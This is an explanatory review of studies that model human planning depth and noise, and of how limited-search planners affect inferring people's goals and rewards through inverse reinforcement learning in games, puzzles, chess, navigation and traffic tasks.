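"Own line" is the length of the longest useful line that the move creates. "Blocked line" is the length of the line the opponent could have made on that square, minus a half unless that line would have won. The deduction is there because people tend to care more about attack than defence. If four in a row wins, a move that extends the player's own line to three scores about 2 points more than an equally central move that stops the opponent from reaching three. The player chooses with the Boltzmann formula at β = 1, so it is about eight times as likely to extend its own line as to block.

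In one experiment, 238 people read the rules of a game and estimated how likely it was to end in a draw and how likely the first player was to win if it didn't. Collins and colleagues combined the answers into an expected payoff for the first player, from −1 for certain defeat to 1 for certain victory. If 20% of games end in a draw and the first player wins 70% of the rest, the payoff is 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.32. The model estimates this payoff by simulating six games against itself and averaging the results.

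| How the model imagines people playing | Share of variation in people's judgements explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| One step ahead, with random variation in choice | 0.81 |
| About five steps ahead, with a more complex scoring rule | 0.65 |
| Near-expert play, using 10,000 rounds of search per move | 0.60 |
| One step ahead, always choosing the highest score | 0.53 |
| Completely random moves | 0.47 |

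Judgements from one half of the participants predicted those from the other half with an R² of 0.82, so the first model does about as well as any model could. Replacing shallow search with deep search made the fit worse, and so did removing the randomness. Beginners' judgements therefore fit a Boltzmann choice among values from a very short search. They don't support a pure search-budget model or the usual Boltzmann model, which adds noise to the true long-run values.

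The two comparisons are harder to interpret than the table suggests. The five-step model also scores positions differently, and the scoring seems to matter more than depth alone. When Collins and colleagues kept the simple approach but had the model search three steps ahead instead of one, the fit was only slightly worse. The randomness may matter because a player that always takes the highest score will play almost the same game every time. Six imagined games then tend to give the same winner, whereas people's estimates are graded. The low R² of 0.53 shows that people expect play to vary, but it does not by itself show that any one player chooses at random.

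The figure of six games is also an indirect estimate. Collins and colleagues chose it because it reproduces how much participants disagreed with one another. If everyone imagined hundreds of games, their estimates would be nearly identical. When Collins and colleagues allowed for people abandoning an imagined game before the end, the best-fitting number was closer to four.

In a second experiment, which tested real moves, 302 people played one another once at each of several games, for a bonus of 50 cents per win. On a typical move, the one-step model gave the person's choice about 1.7 times the probability that the five-step model gave it, and twice the probability it would have under random play. The researchers held β at 1 for both models. Because the five-step model adds up patterns over the whole board, it may produce larger differences in value, so part of its poor fit could come from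 putting too much probability on the moves it values most. But when the researchers let β vary and treated each person as a mixture of the three kinds of player, the one-step model made up more than half of the mixture for 243 of the 302 people.

Late in a game, deeper models did about as well as the one-step model. Fewer squares are empty by then, so looking further ahead takes less work, and players may also try harder when the result is close.

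These results seem to conflict with the four-in-a-row results, where people's fitted depth was between four and six moves. Practice explains some of the difference, since van Opheusden and colleagues' participants played the same game for half an hour or more. But their fitted depth was already around five in the first session. The scoring rules probably explain much of the rest. A rule that rewards blocking a line of three leads a player to the same move as searching two steps ahead and seeing the opponent win. A person who uses such a rule can have a depth of one in Collins and colleagues' model and still avoid the mistakes that shallow search would otherwise cause.

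### Puzzles that need a certain depth

*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* used puzzles that require different depths of planning. Participants traced a path on a phone through all the gems in a grid without visiting any point twice, and had 60 seconds for each of 90 puzzles. In the easiest puzzles, always going to the nearest gem works. In others, it leads to a dead end, and a player who takes the shortest available route has to plan up to eight gems ahead.

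The researchers compared each person's path, up to the first time they turned back, with the paths of eight planners that looked one to eight gems ahead. In every group of puzzles, the planner that most often fit best was the one that looked only as far ahead as the puzzles required. People evidently do not have a fixed planning depth that an analyst could measure in easy problems and apply to hard ones. They adapted only partly, however, because they solved fewer of the puzzles that required more depth.

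Adding noise to the planners improved their fit. The best version, which fitted better than one with Boltzmann choice, followed its plan most of the time and otherwise took a random step. Its fitted level of randomness rose with the required depth (a correlation of 0.6). With this noise included, however, the researchers could no longer distinguish people who adapt their depth from people who always plan eight gems ahead and make random slips. The analysis also covers only the 65 of 160 recruits who tried at least 80 puzzles, and they may have been unusually keen planners.

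Participants also made detours through points with many connections. A model based on shortest routes explained their choice of points less well than one that treated all possible points equally. The researchers suggest that people wanted other routes available in case the plan failed. An observer who assumed complete planning would have to conclude that they liked long routes or points with many connections.

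### Stopping at a large loss

Huys and colleagues tested whether people stop thinking through a sequence of moves when it reaches a large loss. They asked 46 people to move among six boxes. Each box led to two others, and each move won or lost points. Participants knew how many moves they had, from two to eight, and had to find the sequence with the highest total. One move won 140 points, but reaching it often meant taking a large loss first.

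Planning only as far as a loss can look exactly like a strong dislike of losing. Suppose a path loses 100 points and then wins 140. A person who plans only as far as the loss values the path at −100. An analyst who assumes that she saw the whole path, with its net gain of 40, can explain her valuation by supposing that she counts a loss of 100 as 240. Raising the later prize to 300 distinguishes the two explanations. A person who dislikes losses that much now values the path at 300 − 240 = 60 and takes it, but a person who plans only as far as the loss still values it at −100.

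Huys and colleagues therefore fitted models with both effects. People did weigh losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but even with this accounted for, a model in which they were also more likely to stop searching after a large loss explained their choices better. In the best model, 40 of the 46 participants showed this extra tendency. People were also more willing to go through a loss when few moves remained. They took the best path through a loss in a three-move problem but tended to miss the same three moves when these came at the end of a five-move problem, where there was more to search.

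A model of complete search predicted 77% of choices, and the best model predicted 91%. Besides stopping the search at losses, the best model includes a general tendency to stop early and a pull towards boxes that had usually led to rewards, and these account for part of the improvement. From one box, losing 20 points was usually a good move because it led to a prize of 140. The pull towards that box's usual reward led people to choose the loss over a gain of 20 about 40% of the time even when they had only one move left and could not reach the prize. Looking further ahead would not have prevented this mistake, because there were no later moves to consider.

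Huys and colleagues argue that stopping at losses is a reflex, because people did it as much when it lowered their score as when it didn't. People may instead search wherever it seems most useful, which is rarely along a path that starts with a large loss. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (2019) shows how a planner that searches this way can produce the same behaviour. Huys and colleagues' comparison had only about 15 people per group, so it could have missed a moderate difference in how often people stopped.

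*A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* (Faulkner, Huys and colleagues, 2022) found the same tendency to prune in 61 new participants, with no difference between the depressed and healthy groups. Its best model also weighted gains and losses separately, which had not improved the best model in the original study. Limited search and a distaste for losses may therefore both affect choices, and an analyst who includes only one will exaggerate its effect.

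Low probabilities, as well as losses, can make people stop planning ahead. In *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* (2025), participants steering a spaceship between planets tended to ignore unlikely outcomes. Older adults planned less far ahead than younger ones and also chose more erratically. An analyst who let only β differ between the age groups would have attributed both differences to noise. In *How to divide and conquer the world one step at a time*, Daniel and colleagues (2015) describe a later study by Huys's group in which people took two other shortcuts, planning long sequences in pieces and reusing solutions from earlier problems.

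### Search or pattern recognition

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether strong chess players search more or recognise more in a position. In the 1940s Adriaan de Groot found that top players and amateurs examined similar numbers of positions to similar depths. William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed in 1973 that experts recognise familiar groups of pieces, which bring good moves to mind. On this view, beginners make mistakes because they judge positions poorly, and a longer search would do little to correct them.

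Some of the best evidence that chess experts rely mainly on recognition comes from exhibition matches. Fernand Gobet and Simon's *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996) examined a top grandmaster who played about six other grandmasters at once. He had much less time for each move than in a tournament, but his results were only slightly worse. This shows that a player can remain strong with little time, but not that he played without search, because an expert who evaluates positions quickly can look several moves ahead in a few seconds. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst later used grandmasters' errors at different speeds to argue that search is important, and Gobet defended recognition in his reply, *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*.

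Pattern recognition and search can be combined, and the title of another paper, *Pattern recognition makes search possible*, sums up one way to do so. Gobet's *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* (1997) proposes that stored patterns help players keep track of imagined positions, so a player who recognises more patterns can also search further.

The four-in-a-row results fit this combination. Van Opheusden and colleagues showed people a board for ten seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Experienced players reproduced the patterns that matter in the game better than newcomers did. The researchers suggest that experienced players take in positions faster and so have time to evaluate more of them. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, accept that players in the study searched deeper as they improved.

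Whether van Opheusden and colleagues' four-in-a-row study favours search depends partly on what counts as recognition. They treat fewer oversights as better attention, but noticing a three-in-a-row is also pattern recognition, and the drop in oversights accounted for more of the learners' improvement than deeper search did. The weights learners gave to different patterns did not improve, but in this game it is fairly obvious that three in a row is better than two. Many chess patterns are much harder to value, and van Opheusden and colleagues expect knowledge of them to matter more there. The larger search budgets that Jacob and colleagues inferred for stronger chess players could therefore partly reflect better judgement.

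A player who misses a win still wanted to win, whichever side is right about why she missed it. The disagreement therefore matters little for inferring her preferences, but more for helping her. Extra time helps a player who ran out of it, while one who does not recognise a threat needs someone to point it out.

### Whether fitted depth is real lookahead

A fitted depth of five does not mean that a person consciously imagined five moves. Participants in the four-in-a-row study tended to report fewer. The noise in the model also accumulates along each line of play, so its plans are definite for the first few moves and vague after that. According to Collins and colleagues, the average search in the fitted model runs for 636 rounds, each scoring every legal move in some position, which is more than anyone could do deliberately in the time a move usually takes.

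The stopping rule inflates the estimated depth because the simulated player stops at random, so it often keeps searching after its decision has become clear. When van Opheusden and colleagues let it stop once further search was unlikely to change the move, the estimate fell. They could not infer from choices alone how readily people stop, so they could not determine the true depth. But estimated depth still increased with practice under a range of stopping rules. Fitted depth is therefore more reliable for comparing how far players look ahead than for measuring how many moves each of them sees.

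The neural network predicted people's moves better than the search model did, although it has no procedure for exploring a tree of moves. Good predictions therefore do not prove that people search, so Van Opheusden and colleagues checked the search model against data they had not used to fit it.

As one check, the researchers estimated each person's parameters from their moves, then used the size of the simulated search in each position to predict the response time. Predicted and actual times had a modest average correlation of 0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the variation. Other theories predict something similar, since people may take longer over any close decision, even if they are only comparing two noisy impressions.

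Eye movements provide a stronger check. For ten players, van Opheusden and colleagues compared the empty squares that the simulated search visited with the squares that the player looked at, and found an average correlation of 0.54. They report that the match came from the deeper parts of the search, some of them seven moves ahead. This matters because players would look at promising squares even if they considered only their next move. The result is the most direct evidence that fitted depth reflects real lookahead, but it comes from only ten people, and a glance at a square does not show whether the player was imagining a future move there or noticing a pattern.

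Researchers can read a language model's search instead of inferring it. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) tests how well different parts of the lines of play that a model writes out before moving predict its move. One analysis uses the whole written search, and another uses only the positions after the first move. The paper concludes that the models plan short-sightedly, even when they have written out deeper lines. If people do the same, a player's eyes could follow a line seven moves deep without that line affecting her move.

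## Inverse reinforcement learning with limited planners on human data

Researchers who study four-in-a-row know that both players want to win. They use inverse reinforcement learning when they don't know what people want, which means estimating the reward and the planner together. Several groups have done this with limited-search planners. They mostly judged the results by how well the fitted model predicts behaviour, because they had no true reward to compare with the inferred one.

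### Three tests of the latent inference budget model

Jacob and colleagues treat the search budget as a hidden quantity that differs between people, and they tested their model on mazes, a colour-description game and chess.

| Test | Groups with their own parameters | Budget model | Rival model | What varies in the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes (simulated) | Each agent | 44% | 20% | Boltzmann β |
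| Colour game | Levels of player skill | 84.0% | 83.9% | Boltzmann β |
| Colour game | Levels of difficulty | 82.7% | 83.5% | Boltzmann β |
| Chess | Player's rating | 44.17% | 43.77% | Exploration in the search |
| Chess | Opponent's rating | 44.17% | 43.84% | Exploration in the search |
| Chess | Time allowed | 44.15% | 43.61% | Exploration in the search |

The mazes produced by far the largest gap, but the moves came from simulated agents, not people, and those agents searched exactly as the budget model assumes. The Boltzmann model was also a weak baseline here, since guessing at random among the four compass directions would be right 25% of the time. Jacob and colleagues attribute the budget model's remaining errors to mistakes in the inferred rewards, although some must come from the randomness in the agents' moves. If they are right, even the correct planner and budgets were not enough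 to fully recover the agents' rewards.

In the colour game, a speaker and a listener see the same three colours, and the speaker describes one of them so that the listener picks it. "Purple" is a poor description if two of the colours are purple, so a speaker who considers how the listener will interpret it may call the bluer one "blue". The budget is the number of steps of such reasoning. Jacob and colleagues used 46,994 rounds from 948 games played by people, and predicted from the speaker's words which colour the speaker was describing.

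They kept about 4,700 rounds for testing, so the budget model's lead when they grouped players by skill was about five rounds, and its deficit when they grouped games by difficulty was about 38. When they predicted the listener's pick, the budget model was again ahead for skill, by 0.8 points, and behind for difficulty, by 0.6. A model with no reasoning about the other player already identified the speaker's colour 83.3% of the time, which left little for either account of error to explain.

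In chess, the budget is the number of positions examined. The rival model's parameter sets how strongly the search favours moves that people usually play, so it controls exploration within the search and is not a Boltzmann temperature. Under all three groupings, the budget model correctly predicted 40 to 65 more of the 12,040 test moves than the rival did. Adding search at all made a bigger difference, raising accuracy from 42.1% for a program that imitated human moves without searching to 43.6% for one that always examined 100 positions.

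The inferred budgets are more informative than these small gaps. In the colour game, the weakest pairs seemed to use words only literally, while stronger pairs sometimes took the listener into account. This extra round of reasoning appeared only for the hardest sets of colours. The fitted Boltzmann temperatures showed no clear pattern. In chess, the inferred budget was larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents, and in slower games. The exploration parameter followed a similar but weaker trend, with stronger players relying less on the usual move and more on search.

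Neither human test shows that a budget model changes the preferences an analyst infers. In the colour game, the experimenters assigned the speaker a colour, and both players won if the listener picked it. The colour was a kind of hidden goal, and the two models identified it about equally often. In chess, Jacob and colleagues first estimated the value of each position from about six million moves, then held those values fixed while fitting the budgets. The model therefore assigns the same preferences to players with large and small budgets.

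### Inferring goals, and how people infer them

The 2020 study by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues comes closer to preference inference, because an observer has to work out which of several goals an agent is pursuing. They tested their planner, which searches a little, acts and searches again, on four tasks: taking a taxi passenger to a destination, navigating the maze with keys and gems, stacking lettered blocks into a word, and attacking a network of up to ten servers.

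They compared it with two Boltzmann observers. A Boltzmann observer needs the long-run value of every action under every possible goal. The first observer estimated these values from positions sampled at random. The second sampled only positions on the paths the agents were going to take, an advantage no real observer would have.

| Task | Possible goals | Limited planner | Boltzmann | Boltzmann with help |
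|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 53%, then 67% | 33%, then 92% | 42%, then 86% |
| Keys and gems | 3 | 74%, then 74% | 33%, then 33% | 44%, then 80% |
| Block words | 5 | 78%, then 91% | 42%, then 56% | 73%, then 96% |
| Network attacks | 20 | 65%, then 87% | 5%, then 5% | 94%, then 100% |

The figures show how often each observer ranked the true goal first, after a quarter and then three quarters of the path. The unaided Boltzmann observer did badly mainly because its values did not converge outside the taxi task. In the network task, it did no better than choosing one of the 20 goals at random. The limited planner does not need these values, which is a practical advantage in large tasks.

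However, this is weak evidence about how agents make mistakes. By three quarters of the way through, the Boltzmann observer with help was more accurate than the limited planner in all four tasks. The limited planner was more accurate early on in three of them, and it gave the right answer a higher probability. At the three-quarter mark in the block task, it gave the true word an average probability of 0.90, compared with 0.45 for the Boltzmann observer. But the agents in these tests were either optimal or simulated with the limited planner, so the tests favored it, just as the maze tests favored the budget model.

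Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also had five people act in the maze and the block task, with 30 paths each. By the three-quarter mark, their method identified the person's goal 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in the block task. The method therefore works on people even though nobody knows how they plan. The comparison with the Boltzmann observers used only simulated agents, so these figures don't show which model suits people better.

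In a separate test, eight people watched ten paths through the maze, six of which included detours or dead ends, and judged which gem the agent was after. Their judgments correlated at 0.89 with those of the limited-planner observer and 0.51 with those of the Boltzmann observer. On one path, the agent seemed to head for the yellow gem, then turned back for a second key that it needed only for the blue gem. People and the limited-planner observer then switched to blue. The Boltzmann observer continued to favour yellow because every action is noisy in its model, which makes undoing an earlier move a fairly ordinary slip.

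The eight people were interpreting someone else's choices. Their judgments suggest that people expect others to plan in stages, just as the participants who explained Alice's trip to the donut shop expected others to give in to temptation. Many people could share these expectations and still be wrong about how people choose. An assistant that has to explain its guesses to users might benefit from making the same assumptions, but one that infers a user's goal needs a model of how that user actually plans.

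In a 2024 study by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, also about interpretation, 100 people watched someone stack lettered blocks and typed guesses about the word being spelled. A model observer that generated a few likely words and checked them against the moves matched people's guesses better than one that evaluated every possible word (an overlap of 0.33 to 0.36, against 0.31). The closest match tracked only two words at a time. The experiment tested a limit on how many goals the observer evaluates. It does not compare theories of error, because both observers assumed the same planner, with a limited search and a Boltzmann choice at β = 1.

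### A horizon that does not limit foresight

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* uses far more data than any of these studies. Its planner has a horizon, H, the number of random steps the simulated driver takes before following the best path. At H = 0 the driver follows the best path from the start, and with an infinite H the method is equivalent to maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

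The horizon H limits only the number of steps over which the simulated driver chooses randomly. Even when H is 1, the value of each turn includes the best route from there to the destination, so the driver still plans the whole trip. The engineers contrast this with an earlier method that gave no reward to anything beyond its horizon, which would limit the driver's foresight. Their horizon instead saves computation, because simulating random choice over many steps takes a lot of it.

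Accuracy differed little between horizons. In a set of metropolitan areas, using the richest reward model, the method reproduced 49.9% of car trips exactly with H = 1, 50.1% with an infinite H, and 50.3% with a horizon in between. The corresponding figures for two-wheelers were 55.5%, 54.9% and 55.6%. Removing the randomness lowered accuracy by about three percentage points. The choice of reward model affected accuracy more than the horizon did. With the in-between horizon, replacing a simple weighted sum of road features with the richest model raised accuracy for car trips from 45.5% to 50.3%.

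The trips are also poor data for studying failed searches, because the drivers were using the app's active navigation, which had already searched the map for them. If the app suggests back streets, a driver may take them even though she would never have found them on her own. Her recorded route then partly reflects the app's earlier estimate of what drivers like.

### Foresight that depends on the situation

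Kim and colleagues ran the most direct test, using a planner that varies in how far ahead it adds up rewards. They fitted it to each person separately in two computer games.

In the first, 52 participants had 30 seconds to guide a figure across busy roads. They scored points for progress and for finishing early, and lost points if a car hit the figure. The second used existing data from 47 people who drove along a three-lane highway and scored more the faster they went. About 72% of the highway rounds ended in a collision.

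The method has two stages:

1. **Learning the reward.** A classifier learns to tell the participant's actions from those of simulated players, and its output serves as the reward. Four simulated players then learn to earn that reward. They share it but add it up over different numbers of steps: 2, 3, 5 or 10 for the pedestrian, and 12, 16, 20 or 24 for the driver, which is 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. Each relies on its own learned estimate for anything later. The two parts of this stage alternate many times.
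2. **Learning when each depth applies.** Kim and colleagues then freeze the reward and the four players. A further network gives each depth a weight in every situation, choosing the weights that make the participant's actions most probable.

Kim and colleagues also gave the simulated players fixed rewards at the end of a round, such as a penalty for a collision, so the first stage did not have to infer everything that people wanted.

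They tested the fitted models on street maps and traffic scenarios held out from training. The table shows how often each model's most probable action matched the participant's, and the model's average log loss per action.

| Model | Pedestrian accuracy | Pedestrian log loss | Highway accuracy | Highway log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method, full planning | 54.9% | 15.67 | 62.9% | 4.42 |
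| One limited depth | 61.0% | 2.11 | 65.4% | 2.68 |
| Four depths, weights fixed in each round | 61.7% | 1.66 | 67.5% | 1.74 |
| Four depths, weights vary with the situation | 64.7% | 1.58 | 71.8% | 1.51 |
| Direct imitation, no reward | 68.9% | 0.95 | 79.4% | 0.62 |

The full model clearly beats the standard method, but the improvement is less impressive when compared with simple baselines. On the highway, participants pressed nothing in 79.4% of the time steps held back for testing. Predicting "no action" every time would be more accurate than any of the models that learn a reward, and as accurate as direct imitation. Giving all five actions equal probability would result in a log loss of 1.61, only slightly worse than the full model's 1.58 and 1.51. The standard method's 15.67 means it often gave almost no probability to what the pedestrian did.

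### How much of the gain comes from depth

A model with four planners might fit better than a model with one simply because it has more freedom. To address this, Kim and colleagues compared the full model with the version whose weights stay fixed throughout each round, which has the same four planners and the same number of parameters. Letting the weights change with the situation raised accuracy by 3.0 points for pedestrians and 4.3 for drivers, so extra parameters cannot explain that part of the gain.

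In one of the highway training runs, accuracy was 62.4% with the standard method and 65.1% with a single limited depth. Giving four depths equal weight in every situation raised it to 68.8%, fitting the weights but keeping them constant gave 69.4%, and letting the weights depend on the situation gave 72.0%. The largest single gain, 3.7 points, came from averaging four planners without any information about when people look further ahead.

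Averaging planners can help for reasons unrelated to foresight. If one planner gives nearly all its probability to the driver braking and another to her changing lanes, their average gives some probability to both, which avoids the huge penalties that a single overconfident planner incurs. A stricter control would combine four full-horizon planners trained from different random starting points, with weights that vary with the situation in the same way. Kim and colleagues did not include this control, so their tests isolate the value of changing the weights better than the value of limited depth.

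It is also uncertain how well the fitted depth measures foresight. Kim and colleagues note that if a planner's learned estimate of later rewards were exact, its depth would not affect, on average, how it valued an action. The four planners differ because these estimates are imperfect, and a planner with a lower depth relies on them more. On new stretches of highway, the planner with a depth of 12 crashed in about 87% of rounds, and the one with a depth of 24 in about 78%.

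The inferred depth changed in opposite directions near vehicles in the two games. Pedestrians seemed to look less far ahead when a car was next to them, while drivers seemed to look further ahead when they were close behind one. People with higher scores for impulsive action tended to show larger shifts, though this link was significant only on the highway. Even there, repeating the training produced rather different shifts for the same people, with correlations of only about 0.2 between runs.

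More anxious pedestrians had inferred depths that varied less from one situation to another (a correlation of −0.30). When Kim and colleagues accounted for task scores, the correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer significant. To check what their method could recover, they also simulated players whose mix of depths was the same in every situation. The variation inferred for these players still had a correlation of −0.24 with anxiety. The link may therefore reflect how far ahead anxious people look overall rather than how they adapt to different situations.

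A more basic ambiguity, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge, is that the inferred depth can also shift when a player's actual depth stays the same but their choices become more erratic near a car. The data cannot distinguish such a player from one who looks less far ahead there.

### The inferred rewards hardly changed

The limited planner predicted people better than the standard method did, but the two methods inferred much the same preferences. Kim and colleagues compared the rewards that the two methods learned for each participant, and the correlation averaged about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers.

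Training is partly random, so two runs of the same method also infer slightly different rewards. For pedestrians, the correlation between two runs was about 0.80 with the new method and 0.85 with the standard one. For drivers, it was about 0.87 and 0.83. Roughly correcting for this variation raises the agreement between the methods to about 0.91 for pedestrians and 1.0 for drivers. Changing the planner thus had a modest effect on the pedestrians' inferred rewards and no detectable effect on the drivers'.

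The two methods' pedestrian rewards differed most when the player stood at the roadside with a car very close. Kim and colleagues converted each reward into choice probabilities and subtracted the probability of waiting from the probability of stepping forward. In that situation, the result was 0.20 under the standard method and 0.05 under theirs. In most other situations, the two methods' results were within 0.08 of each other. An overall correlation can hide such a disagreement, which would matter a good deal for a pedestrian assistant because it occurs just before someone steps into the road.

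Kim and colleagues sorted the pedestrian game into ten kinds of situation, according to where the player was and how close the nearest car was. Participants waited more often than they stepped forward in six of them, yet the rewards inferred by both methods favoured stepping forward in all ten. Neither method concluded that people enjoy waiting, a mistake a cruder method might make, because both could explain waiting by what would happen after a careless step.

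The agreement suggests that an analyst who only wants the reward can reasonably keep the standard planner for these games, where a mistake usually has consequences within seconds and little that matters lies much further ahead than players search. This doesn't extend to the shopper at the station, who chose the worse shop because the way to the better one was hard to find. The two kinds of planner lead to different conclusions about which shop she prefers, and neither traffic game contains a comparable choice.

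Agreement between the two rewards also does not show that either is right. Both methods learned from the same people with the same kind of classifier and received the same fixed rewards at the end of a round, so they could share an error. Kim and colleagues describe their reward as a summary of one person's behaviour in one environment, and do not claim to have found the true one. Comparing the rewards with the games' scoring rules would be a partial check, because the pedestrians earned a bonus for high scores and so had a known reason to want them.

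### Rivals that keep full planning

Some other researchers explain the same kinds of error by fitting a discount factor instead of limiting the search. Kim and colleagues cite a method by Yao and colleagues (2024) that gives each person a separate discount factor and everyone the same reward. For the driver, turning left takes three minutes and then nine, while going straight on takes one and then sixteen. She would stay on the main road if she gave the second stretch less than about 29% of the weight of the first. A discount factor that low fits her behaviour, but it implies that she is extremely impatient and that showing her the back streets on a map would not help.

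A second approach fits each person's skill, usually as a separate β. An analyst can then give more weight to trips by drivers who know the city than to trips by newcomers. This helps when people differ in how erratic they are, but no β of zero or more helps with a skilled driver who consistently makes the same mistake.

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) instead lets β vary with the situation, so choices can be noisier at a confusing junction than at a simple one. This is the obvious alternative to Kim and colleagues' planner, since it formalises the pedestrian who panics near cars. Varying β accounts for difficulty, which a fixed β does not, but it makes preferences harder to infer. If every junction has two exits and its own β, the model can match any frequency of 50% or more for the better exit, however much the exits differ in value. The analyst would learn which exit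 the driver prefers at each junction but not how strongly, unless something else limits how β can vary.

The policy-level alternative changes the unit to which the noise applies. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, start from the observation that people's mistakes tend to repeat. If someone walks to work by a slightly longer route four days in a row, she will probably take it on the fifth. The usual Boltzmann model ignores those four days when the reward is already known, and predicts the shortest route again. Laidlaw and Dragan instead suppose that a person draws a whole policy, with probability

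P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

where J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but a person who has drawn a slightly bad one sticks to it. Watching her act then reveals which policy she has.

A simplified version with two habits shows the effect. Suppose a driver who cares only about time has the main-road habit with 10% probability and the back-street habit with 90% probability, and follows her habit on 95% of days. Before anyone observes her, she has a 14% chance of taking the main road on a given day. A model that treats the days as independent still predicts a 14% chance after four days on the main road. In the habit model, those four days make the main-road habit almost certain, and the predicted chance for the fifth day rises to 95%.

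Habits also change what repeated choices reveal about preferences. Suppose the two chances are reversed for a driver who prefers the main road, and the analyst starts with even odds between the two kinds of driver. One trip along the main road raises the analyst's belief that she prefers it to 86%. Five trips raise it to 90%, and more trips leave it there because they only confirm the habit. With independent slips one time in ten, five trips raised the same belief above 99.99%. The analyst is therefore much less confident under the habit model, but still leans towards the wrong answer if she takes the main road only because she never worked out where the left turn leads.

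Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The model predicted people's actions far more accurately than the usual Boltzmann model. With less than three minutes of data from a person, it did about as well as an imitation model trained on much more human data. They also used it to train an artificial partner, which cooperated better with a simulated human than a partner trained with the Boltzmann model did.

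These results are good evidence that human errors are related over time. They are not evidence about inferred preferences, because Laidlaw and Dragan gave the model the reward for the task. They hope that running their model in reverse will lead to more accurate rewards. They also don't settle why the errors are consistent, and list biases, muscle memory and limited computation among the possible causes. A limited planner that always stops at the same depth would also repeat its mistakes, so the policy-level model's good predictions are much stronger evidence against independent slips than against limited search.

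Kim and colleagues did not fit any of these rivals to their traffic data. They compared their planner with the standard method, direct imitation and a simple rule based on the time to a collision. They suggest putting participants under time pressure to test whether the inferred depth changes as it should, but a lower β also predicts more mistakes when people hurry. Varying when a danger arrives would separate the explanations better. Suppose that stepping out now leads to a collision after either one second or four, with the same penalty and the same chance of avoiding it. A pedestrian who looks two seconds ahead will avoid the collision at one second but not the one at four. One who foresees both collisions but chooses erratically near cars should avoid the later one more often, because the car is further away when she decides.
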